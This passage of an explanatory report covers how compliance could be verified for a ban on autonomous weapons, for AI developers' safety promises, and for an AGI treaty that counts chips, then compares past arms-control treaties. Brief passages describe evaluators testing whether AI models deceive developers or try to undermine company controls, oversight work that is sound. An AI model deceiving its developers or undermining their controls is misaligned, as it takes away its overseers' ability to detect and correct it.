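The waiting period that Amodei proposed would restrain a company only if somebody could tell when it had finished a much stronger model and whether it had started using that model to build the next one. This requires verification, which means gathering evidence that a party is keeping an agreement. Inspectors enforcing a ban on autonomous weapons would have to establish whether a person or a machine chose the target in a particular attack. Inspectors checking developers' promises would have to see how companies train and test their models. Under a treaty on AGI, inspectors would have to know where the world's AI chips are and what their owners are doing with them.

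### The same drone with different software

An inspector could count, photograph and measure an army's armed drones without learning whether any of them is an autonomous weapon. A drone that waits for an operator's order and one that picks its own target may be the same model with different software. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that an army might convert one into the other by changing a software setting. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that favours a ban.

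A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check. These vehicles have no room for a crew, and inspectors can see bomb bays, machine guns and missile mounting points from the outside. But Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, counted around 40 countries that already had armed drones and did not expect them to give the drones up.

Inspectors could ask to read the software instead. Altmann expected armed forces to refuse, and pointed out that even if they agreed, the inspection would not help much, because an army could load a different version soon after the inspectors left. He concluded that nobody could confirm in advance that a drone was unable to attack on its own. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had similarly called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", although it wanted research into ways of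 verifying compliance.

### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking how a weapon had been used rather than trying to prove what it could do. Their treaty would require a responsible person to select each target and order each attack, and require states to keep evidence of the order.

The scheme relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. The common SHA-256 function produces 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. Someone who holds the code can therefore confirm later that a file is unaltered without having seen it before.

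In Altmann's updated version, the scheme has six steps:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and the commander. The weapon separately records when it fired.
2. The state keeps these full records in "black boxes" of its own.
3. A "glass box", so called because its hardware and software are open to inspection, stores a hash of the record and the time of the command.
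4. The control station sends this information to a second glass box on the weapon, which shows that the two were in contact.
5. A treaty organisation collects the hashes during inspections or over a secure channel.
6. Some months later, the organisation asks for the full records of certain attacks, computes their hashes again and compares them with the ones it already holds.

Suppose the control station logged an order at 14:03:07 and the drone fired at 14:03:09. Those times would be consistent with human control. If the drone had fired at 14:03:05, the order could not have caused the attack. If the state had edited the video before handing it over, the edited video's hash would not match the original's.

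Some weapons need different rules. A drone that destroys itself in the attack would send its data to the control station beforehand, and the station would store both hashes. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt some systems that shoot down incoming missiles and shells, because people react too slowly to order each shot. A person would still have to supervise these systems, which would never be allowed to fire at people.

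The organisation would choose some attacks at random and others because they looked suspicious, for example because a drone reacted faster than any operator could or a swarm split into more groups than the available operators could control. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) suggested examining drones that had been shot down. A drone that cannot receive commands probably acted on its own, while one without a specialised AI chip probably didn't. Finding such a chip proves little, because remotely controlled drones may carry one too.

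These clues are weaker evidence than a sealed record. Encryption can prevent investigators from analyzing a military drone, and hundreds of drones flying together may be following preprogrammed routes. But investigators can collect the clues without the attacker's help, so the clues would be useful against a state that had stayed out of the treaty or used an unregistered weapon, where there would be no sealed record to request.

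### Secrecy, software changes and jamming

Armies will not want to show outsiders how they fight. Gubrud and Altmann answer that the hashes reveal nothing useful even if someone steals the whole database, and that a state could disclose only selected details of an attack. Altmann adds that the treaty organisation would wait until the full records no longer mattered to the fighting, probably about a year at most. This answer is good for the hashes but weaker for the records, because a video may show the quality of a sensor that the army still uses, or evidence of a war crime. A state that refused to hand over the video might be hiding either of these or an autonomous attack.

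The scheme deals better with quick software changes because it checks individual attacks, so it doesn't matter what software the drone carried the week before. But a state could comply for years, prepare autonomous software in secret and install it when a war began, and its enemy might learn of this only after the first attacks. Gubrud and Altmann replied that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which is hard to conceal on a large scale. That is plausible for swarms meant to destroy warships or air defences, but less so for small weapons. Kallenborn notes that hobbyists have built paintball turrets that aim and fire by themselves.

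Jamming is a harder problem, and neither of the papers that set out the scheme discusses it. If an enemy blocks the radio link to a drone, an army that obeys the treaty can't attack with it, while an army that cheats can let the drone attack on its own. This gives armies a strong reason to want autonomy. Jamming could also cast suspicion on an honest army. If it began just after the operator gave the order, the identifying code might never reach the drone, and the control station would hold the only evidence of human control. Fibre-optic cables, which Russia and Ukraine both use to steer some of their drones, resist radio jamming but limit how far a drone can fly. Inspectors could still use the scheme to catch some violations when there is jamming, but it does nothing to reduce the military disadvantage of complying.

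A record also shows that somebody pressed a button, but it is much weaker evidence that the person exercised any judgement. Gubrud and Altmann wanted commanders to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's own assessment. If the target was at all ambiguous, the operator might have to take one deliberate action to select it and another to fire. The video would help expose an operator who approved forty targets in a minute, but it would be less useful against one who looked at each target carefully and always agreed with the computer.

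Gubrud and Altmann's scheme is designed to check whether a human ordered each attack, but the two-tier approach discussed in Geneva would allow many weapons that choose targets themselves, provided that people limit the area, duration and types of target. Inspectors would then need to know what limits the commander had set and whether the weapon stayed within them. A sealed record could presumably include these limits too, but Gubrud and Altmann designed theirs for a stricter rule.

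### Does a weapons ban need verification?

Gubrud and Altmann pointed out that the bans on expanding bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and on blinding lasers contain no measures for checking compliance, yet states regularly respect them. Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore agree on the rules first and add inspections later or not at all.

Altmann nevertheless called verification a prerequisite for arms control. If one side secretly kept a banned weapon, it could defeat an honest enemy, so even states that meant to comply would be tempted to cheat. How serious this is depends on what a state would gain by cheating. An army loses little by giving up blinding lasers, but it might lose a great deal by giving up weapons that react in a fraction of a second if its enemy kept them. A treaty without inspections is therefore easier to justify for weapons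 that hunt individual people than for weapons that attack tanks, ships or air defences. Gubrud and Altmann similarly thought their measures were sufficient for weapons aimed at people or at targets of no strategic importance, but expected strategic weapons to need stronger ones.

Altmann expected the equipment to add negligible cost, because armies already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks and hashing software is widely used. But he wrote that the glass boxes still needed development and testing, and that researchers had yet to study systematically how states might cheat. He thought states could start keeping sealed records voluntarily before they agreed on any treaty, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes.

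### What makes a developer's promise checkable?

Developers who promise to cooperate on safety need a different kind of evidence, because their rivals want to know what each company does internally. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear". Such a claim must be precise enough for evidence to count against it. The evidence is rarely proof, but it can make the claim more or less likely to be true.

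Examples of developers' claims range from "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" to a broad promise to act in line with society's interests. An auditor could check the first claim against the company's written protocols and records. For the second, the auditor would first have to decide what society's interests are.

The promise "We will not cut corners" has the same defect. To check it, an inspector would have to compare what a company did with what it would have done without competitors, which nobody can observe. A company that tests a model for two months may have shortened a four-month plan or doubled a one-month plan. The promise also lacks an agreed standard, as Principle 5 does.

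Brundage and colleagues recommended a method from nuclear and aviation safety, in which a company breaks a large claim into smaller ones and gives evidence and an argument for each. A developer might claim that it ran a published list of tests on the exact version it released, that it finished them before the release date, and that nobody relaxed the pass mark after seeing the results. An auditor could check each part against dated logs and interviews with staff. A competitor would then know that the company had done the work it promised, but not that the model was safe, since the tests might have been poor.

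Some of the Seoul commitments are easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework by the deadline. To know whether it has kept a severe risk below an intolerable level, an outsider would need a definition of that level, a way to measure the risk and access to the model. Brundage and colleagues thought outside audits, records that let investigators trace an accident, and precise measurements of computing power could make more claims checkable, but they accepted that some important claims would never be verifiable.

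### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

For several years, outside evaluators mostly tested finished or nearly finished models. In September 2026 Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this was too late, because a model can do harm inside the company developing it long before release. It also argued that the danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures. A test of the final version could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

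Amodei's September plan called for evaluators to work inside each company with access like an employee's. He called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI.

The companies were more cautious about letting evaluators publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors made them public. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over publication because they worried about their trade secrets.

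On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR this kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see the private information and publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices and that the company could not veto their reports. It could require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

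This was a real change in METR's rights. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under earlier terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic did not veto or redact anything, but the three METR researchers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had to rely on Anthropic's choice of what to include.

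On 5 November METR published the first findings from its deeper access, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They show what an evaluator inside a company can add. In August Anthropic had told the public that its research was going significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That claim is precise enough to check, but only with private data. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less certain: the central estimate was just below two, and a figure above two was considered plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

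So the public statement was perhaps accurate, but it sounded more reassuring than the private one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which an outsider could not have concluded from the public report alone.

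However, readers had to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, state that there were redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it redacted the evidence because it could help other developers go faster. The race model gives that reason some support, but with the redactions, a competitor deciding whether to slow down would have METR's judgement and little of the evidence behind it.

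### OpenAI's narrower pilot

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. The terms differ, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published some details of its own. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work, starting in early December, to test whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

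OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about unreleased models, which is a serious limitation because some of the greatest risks arise before release. In return, it can disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. It will also give an unredacted copy of its findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce is taking no payment, and the two plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

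Apollo Research has more time. In the pilot described in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people have four months to study whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's controls and whether anyone would notice. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that limits on access might keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

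Under the other two agreements, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and may set its own priorities within that run, while Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. According to the outline of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company's rules also provide for disclosure periods before publication. A short delay makes sense when a report describes a weakness that others could exploit, but it would be a problem if OpenAI released the model before the report was published.

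NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agreed, but welcomed the choice of evaluators and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to let them in.

### Can a guest be an inspector?

Gyges doubted the whole arrangement, arguing that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had. He also questioned METR's independence, quoting its statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. He thought an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

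The criticism of METR's authority is convincing. Bank supervisors have legal authority, and a bank can't remove them for asking difficult questions. An evaluator who works at a company's invitation can report a broken promise but can't stop the company from breaking it, and might lose access afterwards. The criticism of METR's independence is weaker, because METR did publish a finding that was awkward for Anthropic. A law like the one Amodei proposed in November would address the lack of authority, and it could also protect independence by setting rules on conflicts of interest.

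Evaluators who work at several companies could also help competitors verify each other's compliance, which no company can do alone. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the two adopted the same limit on training, METR could tell each whether the other was keeping to it without passing on technical secrets. METR's role would then be close to that of the neutral third party Bostrom suggested, but it would work only if both companies gave METR enough access and trusted its findings. In December 2026 there was no common limit to check, and the evaluations covered two American companies, so they provided no assurance about laboratories in China.

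### Why a treaty on AGI would count chips

A government that wanted to know whether another country was building AGI could not search for the software, because developers can copy a model's code and weights almost for free and the copies take up no noticeable space. Brundage and colleagues called hardware "uniquely governable" by comparison. A chip can perform only a known number of operations per second, and somebody has to make it from physical materials that inspectors can count and track.

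Most plans for checking an AGI treaty focus on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. They set a threshold, usually a number of operations, and require monitoring of any group of chips large enough to exceed it. Published proposals would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training might use 40% of that capacity, or 4 × 10¹⁴. Ten thousand of these chips would then perform about 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gave roughly that figure for the most powerful systems of the time. A thousand chips could reach a limit of 10²⁴ in the same period.

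Compute is only a proxy for the danger the treaty is meant to address. Two models trained with the same number of operations may differ greatly in what they can do. Inspectors who knew the location of every chip would know who could have trained a large model, but not whether a particular model was dangerous.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals and divides the work into three tasks: monitoring declared sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones.

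### Monitoring the sites that countries declare

Inspectors at a declared data centre could count the chips, install tamper-proof cameras and measure the flow of electricity and data. They could also rerun part of a declared job to confirm that it was what the operator claimed. If they were still unsure, they could have the chips switched off and confirm that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider these measures technically sufficient, mainly because the site can always be shut down as a last resort.

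It is difficult to check for forbidden training runs while letting legitimate work continue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which the site keeps a register of what its chips do, inspectors confirm as many entries as they can, and the operator shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. On the same assumptions as before, a site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run of 10²⁴ operations needs about 700,000 of them, so inspectors would have to account for a little over 90% of the chip-hours. If the limit were 10²³ operations, they would have to account for about 99%.

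Scher and Thiergart think this would be hard because running jobs again requires a data centre that both countries trust to keep secrets, and none exists yet. They see more promise in limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors might allow groups of 128 chips to exchange data quickly within each group but only slowly with the outside. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, which takes little communication, but could not be used efficiently for a large training run.

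### Tracking new chips

Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, which makes the second task easier. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that frontier AI chips need. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and governments could stop production at any factory that refused to cooperate. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient today, because nobody could build a factory for frontier chips in secret.

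The same concentration means that a few governments could determine whether the system works. If the countries where these companies operate took part, most other countries could not obtain large numbers of new chips without the inspectors knowing. If one of them refused, the inspectors might lose track of a large part of the supply. Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside such political questions, as well as legal and commercial ones.

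### Why finding hidden chips fails first

Tracking would not reveal the chips that companies and governments already own. Countries would presumably declare most of these when they joined the treaty, which would bring them under monitoring, but inspectors would have to look for the rest.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, is conspicuous because it draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites above that level. They base this on one study, in which a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. They caution that one study using public data does not show the limits of what is possible, and intelligence agencies may do better.

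Public records also help. The research group Epoch AI combined satellite images with building permits and company documents, and located sites that hold about three million frontier AI chips, or 15% of an estimated 20.2 million. It looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more. It also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, but that roughly a million would stay unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

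Better algorithms make the search harder every year, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips today and 1,000 after the algorithms improve. A treaty that still covered only sites with 10,000 or more chips would miss some that could build the model, so governments would have to lower the threshold and inspectors would have to look for much smaller buildings. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 has no distinctive outward sign.

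The number of sites to check also rises as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. About a hundred H100s can run on 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use that much electricity.

The other two tasks remain more workable because they deal with chips that inspectors already know about. An inspector can watch a registered chip whether it is one of a thousand or one of a million, although watching more sites costs more. To find a hidden chip, the inspector first needs some sign that it exists, and a small site gives off fewer signs and employs fewer people who might report it. All these estimates assume that the owner does not try to hide. If the owner does, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

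METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the threshold may have to fall quickly. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. If AI also speeds up the search for more efficient algorithms, a treaty that was enforceable when governments signed it might soon become unenforceable. Tracking new chips would at least keep the stock of hidden chips from growing, which is a reason to start soon.

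### How feasible is verification?

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic. They conclude that verifying many international agreements on AI is "likely feasible, even if it is needed very soon", provided there is substantial political will and the monitored countries take some part. Like Koopmanschap and Barten, they expect secret data centres to be hard to find, so they would rely mainly on tracking chips through the supply chain. They add that most of the methods they describe still need years of research and development.

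Their optimism depends on inspectors having access. Inspectors admitted to a country can count its chips and install cameras right away, which would make up for technology that does not exist yet, such as chips that securely report their own location. Of the ten methods that Wasil and colleagues sorted by the access they require, five need little or no cooperation from the country: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. These mostly reveal that a site exists or that someone is buying chips. To learn what the chips are doing, a government usually needs an informant, an inspection or chips with special reporting features.

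Inspections therefore depend heavily on political will. Governments that regard each other as military rivals would have to sustain it while inspectors examined some of the most valuable facilities in each country. Whistleblowers and interviews might fill some of the gaps in the technology, since a secret project needs skilled people and any of them might talk. Scher and Thiergart expect these methods to be effective for many kinds of agreement. If inspectors found a violation, someone would still have to decide what to do about it, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave that question to others.

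### The three tasks compared

| | Ban on autonomous weapons | Developers' promises | Treaty on AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What inspectors check** | Whether a person selected the target and ordered the attack | Whether a company carried out the tests and precautions it promised | Where AI chips are and whether anyone is using them for forbidden training |
| **Who checks** | A treaty organisation, with help from independent investigators | Outside evaluators whom the company admits | International inspectors, other governments' intelligence agencies and chip makers |
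| **What the checks reveal** | Hashes soon after an attack, and the full record of selected attacks months later | Private data to the evaluators, and conclusions with redactions to the public | The number and location of chips, and some information about their work |
| **What the checks may miss** | Autonomous software that nobody has used yet, unregistered weapons and careless human approval | Anything outside the agreed access, and companies that admit no evaluators | Small or hidden sites, and dangerous models that need little compute |

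## Which precedents did each model rely on, and do they fit?

The AI researchers who signed the 2015 weapons letter saw a precedent in other scientists' support for arms treaties. They wrote that chemists and biologists had supported the bans on chemical and biological weapons, and that physicists had supported treaties against blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space. The 2017 Asilomar meeting took place where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. People who want states to control AGI often cite nuclear inspections.

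Brundage and colleagues list four conditions that make arms control more likely to succeed:

- A clear line separates forbidden weapons from permitted ones.
- People think the weapon's horror outweighs its military value.
- States can find out whether others are complying.
- The agreement needs only a few states to work.

These are tendencies rather than requirements. Countries have held back from neutron bombs and certain bayonets without a formal agreement. Early twentieth-century rules on submarines, poison gas and air-delivered weapons broke down in wartime, even though governments had genuinely wanted restraint.

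Judged by these conditions, the treaties that campaigners cite compare with a ban on autonomous weapons roughly as follows:

| | Clear line | Horror and military value | Means of checking | States needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological weapons (1972)** | Depends on purpose | Great horror, doubtful value | No inspections | Many |
| **Chemical weapons (1993)** | Depends on purpose and quantity | Great horror, limited value | International inspectors | Many |
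| **Blinding lasers (1995)** | Fairly clear | Great horror, little value | None in the protocol | The few likely makers |
| **Landmines (1997)** | Clear | Visible victims, disputed value | Members' reports, and mines in the ground | Each member benefits from its own clearance |
| **Cluster munitions (2008)** | Clear but technical | Visible victims, considerable value | Members' reports, and unexploded bomblets | As with landmines |
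| **Autonomous weapons** | Disputed | Disputed horror, growing value | Difficult | The main military powers, for weapons that decide battles |

### Lasers that few armies wanted

In October 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to ban the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. Campaigners like this precedent because governments acted before armies had fielded the weapons widely, and did so under a rule requiring consensus. The United States, Russia and China all accepted the protocol. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) argues that the ban also shows how states can prohibit one use of a technology while allowing others. For example, surgeons still correct eyesight with lasers, and armies still aim them at equipment.

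The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to persuade governments that deliberately blinding soldiers was inhumane. France and Germany wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare. The United States, which at first opposed any ban, would accept only a ban on weapons built to blind, and that narrower ban was adopted. Armies gave up very little, because a laser that measures distances or guides bombs remains legal even if it happens to blind someone.

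States would give up much more by banning autonomous weapons, which are fast and resist jamming, than they did by banning blinding lasers. Autonomous weapons are also harder to stigmatise. Almost anyone can imagine going blind, but a person killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as a person killed by a remotely piloted one.

Human Rights Watch acknowledges that blinding lasers are a narrower class of weapon than autonomous weapons. This concession is important because the ban on blinding lasers won American support through its narrow wording. A ban on autonomous weapons that was as easy for states to accept might resemble the very narrow one that China described in 2022.

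### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans its 193 members, including the United States, Russia and China, from developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons. Governments negotiated it in the Conference on Disarmament, which also works by consensus, so the consensus rule doesn't prevent a strong treaty when the main powers want one. They wanted this one by then because the Cold War was over, Washington and Moscow had already agreed to destroy most of their stocks, and gas is of limited use against troops with masks and protective suits.

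Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical, even an ordinary industrial one, counts as a weapon unless its owner has a permitted purpose and an amount that fits that purpose. A hundred tonnes of nerve agent, for example, cannot be for medical research, though a few grams may be. The treaty's organisation makes routine inspections, investigates alleged violations and oversees the destruction of stocks (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Even so, Syria used chemical weapons after joining, and the organisation's members responded by suspending some of Syria's rights.

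Autonomous software is more like a biological weapon, because no large quantity of material gives it away. A laboratory that makes vaccines can also grow dangerous microbes, starting from only a small amount. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats the Biological Weapons Convention as a close parallel for this reason. The convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined but secretly kept developing biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed system of checks, partly to protect companies' proprietary information.

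States accepted the Biological Weapons Convention even though compliance was hard to verify, largely because they expected the weapons to be of little use. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, when the United States had a large nuclear arsenal and saw little need for them. A ban on autonomous weapons would be about as hard to verify, but armies want those weapons far more.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

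In 1996 a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) produced only modest limits on anti-personnel mines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months and sign a complete ban. In December 1997, 122 countries did so, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Only governments that supported a ban had full voting rights in the negotiations, and they could adopt a text by a two-thirds majority. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

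The treaty still achieved a great deal. Ninety-four countries have destroyed their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, and the number of countries with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. For years, even the major holdouts largely avoided using mines.

Campaigners against landmines had photographs of amputees, records from field hospitals, and studies that questioned how much mines helped an army. The ban also benefits a country whatever Russia or China does, because clearing mines from its fields makes its farmers safer. An army that gives up autonomous drones gains much less unless its enemies give them up too.

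Human Rights Watch also draws a parallel about control. The treaty bans mines that explode when a person steps on or comes near them, but it allows mines that a soldier sets off by remote control. The American Claymore mine, for example, is legal when a soldier fires it but banned when it has a tripwire. States have therefore already accepted a ban that depends on how an army sets up a weapon, which is probably the campaigners' best precedent for making a drone's legality depend on its software. But unlike a tripwire, a software setting usually leaves nothing in the field for someone to find.

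Cluster munitions scatter bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. When CCW talks stalled in 2006, Norway led a separate negotiation called the Oslo Process. According to Wan, Tefera and colleagues in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, it differed from the CCW in that states committed to the goal in advance, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included civil society groups. They agreed on a convention in 2008, which has 124 member countries according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026). The United States, Russia and China stayed out of this treaty too, and Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons.

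The cluster convention also contains a precedent that complicates the case for banning autonomous weapons. It exempts munitions with fewer than ten bomblets if each can detect and engage a single target and meets other requirements. Certain anti-tank shells qualify. They release two bomblets that scan the ground for vehicles and fire by themselves. Governments trying to protect civilians thus treated automatic targeting as an improvement, because these shells hit fewer bystanders and leave fewer duds behind. A two-tier treaty on autonomous weapons could keep this exemption, which would be incompatible with a ban on every weapon that picks its own target.

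### Did the campaign copy its predecessors too closely?

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two political scientists in Germany, argued in 2020 that the campaign against autonomous weapons had reused the main argument, the kind of treaty and much the same choice of forum from the campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines. The argument was that the weapons cannot tell civilians from combatants, which will always be true of landmines but may stop being true of drones as engineers improve them.

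Rosert and Sauer also pointed out that autonomy is a function that armies can add to almost any weapon, in varying degrees, so campaigners could not show the public a typical autonomous weapon or a typical injury. The name "killer robots" attracted attention but also made the problem sound like science fiction, which helped governments that called the talks premature. Rosert and Sauer recommended arguing that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity, and asking for a duty to keep weapons under human control. They also wanted the CCW's members to try majority voting before anyone left the forum.

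The treaty that Human Rights Watch outlined in 2020 already followed some of this advice. It included a general duty to maintain meaningful human control and a ban, based partly on dignity, on weapons that target people by data such as their weight or body heat. Governments later moved towards the two-tier approach, which also avoids treating all autonomous weapons alike. The advice on voting was not followed, and the November 2026 conference suggests it was the most important part. By then the campaign had persuaded most governments, and a better argument would probably not have persuaded Russia.

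### What would the landmine route offer now?

World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* noted that campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed attempt. The campaign against autonomous weapons had by then stayed for two cycles of conferences over ten years, and it has since stayed for a third. Rosert and Sauer thought in 2020 that leaving would be premature, because only 30 CCW members supported a ban and no government had taken the lead as Canada and Norway once did. The number of willing states is no longer a problem, since more than 60 had declared themselves ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons before the 2026 conference, compared with the 50 that attended Axworthy's 1996 conference as participants.

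Outside the CCW, these governments could set a deadline, adopt clear prohibitions and outvote anyone who tried to weaken them. Arms companies would lose customers in the member countries. Wan and colleagues favour an Oslo-style process and argue that the Convention on Cluster Munitions has damaged the reputation of countries that still use the weapons, including those that never joined.

The United States, Russia, China and Israel would probably not join the treaty. It could still protect people from their own governments and keep some weapons off the market, but it would do little about an arms race among the countries most able to run one. Some countries that join might also leave later. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the landmine treaty, the last of them in February 2026, and Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty for the duration of the war. *Finland To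 Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reported in October that Finland was moving to restart production. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

*Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), found that Finland changed its mind about the landmine treaty mainly because of what Finns had learned about Russian tactics from the war in Ukraine. Politics in Finland and the United States also played a part, as did Finland's population and economy. Armies have also learned from the war to value drones that resist jamming, so the countries that border Russia would hesitate to join a broad ban on autonomous weapons and might leave it in a crisis. The landmine treaty still has 162 members, though, and a treaty that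 only regulated anti-tank and defensive systems would give frontline states less reason to leave.

The UN General Assembly offers a route between the CCW and a separate conference. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to three. China abstained, but joined in 2020. Supporters of a ban on nuclear weapons also got their treaty adopted by majority vote, in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A holdout may eventually accept rules it finds tolerable, but is much less likely to accept a ban on a weapon it relies on. This is another reason to expect more from a treaty that regulates most autonomous weapons than from one that bans them all.

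### The biologists' pause of 1974

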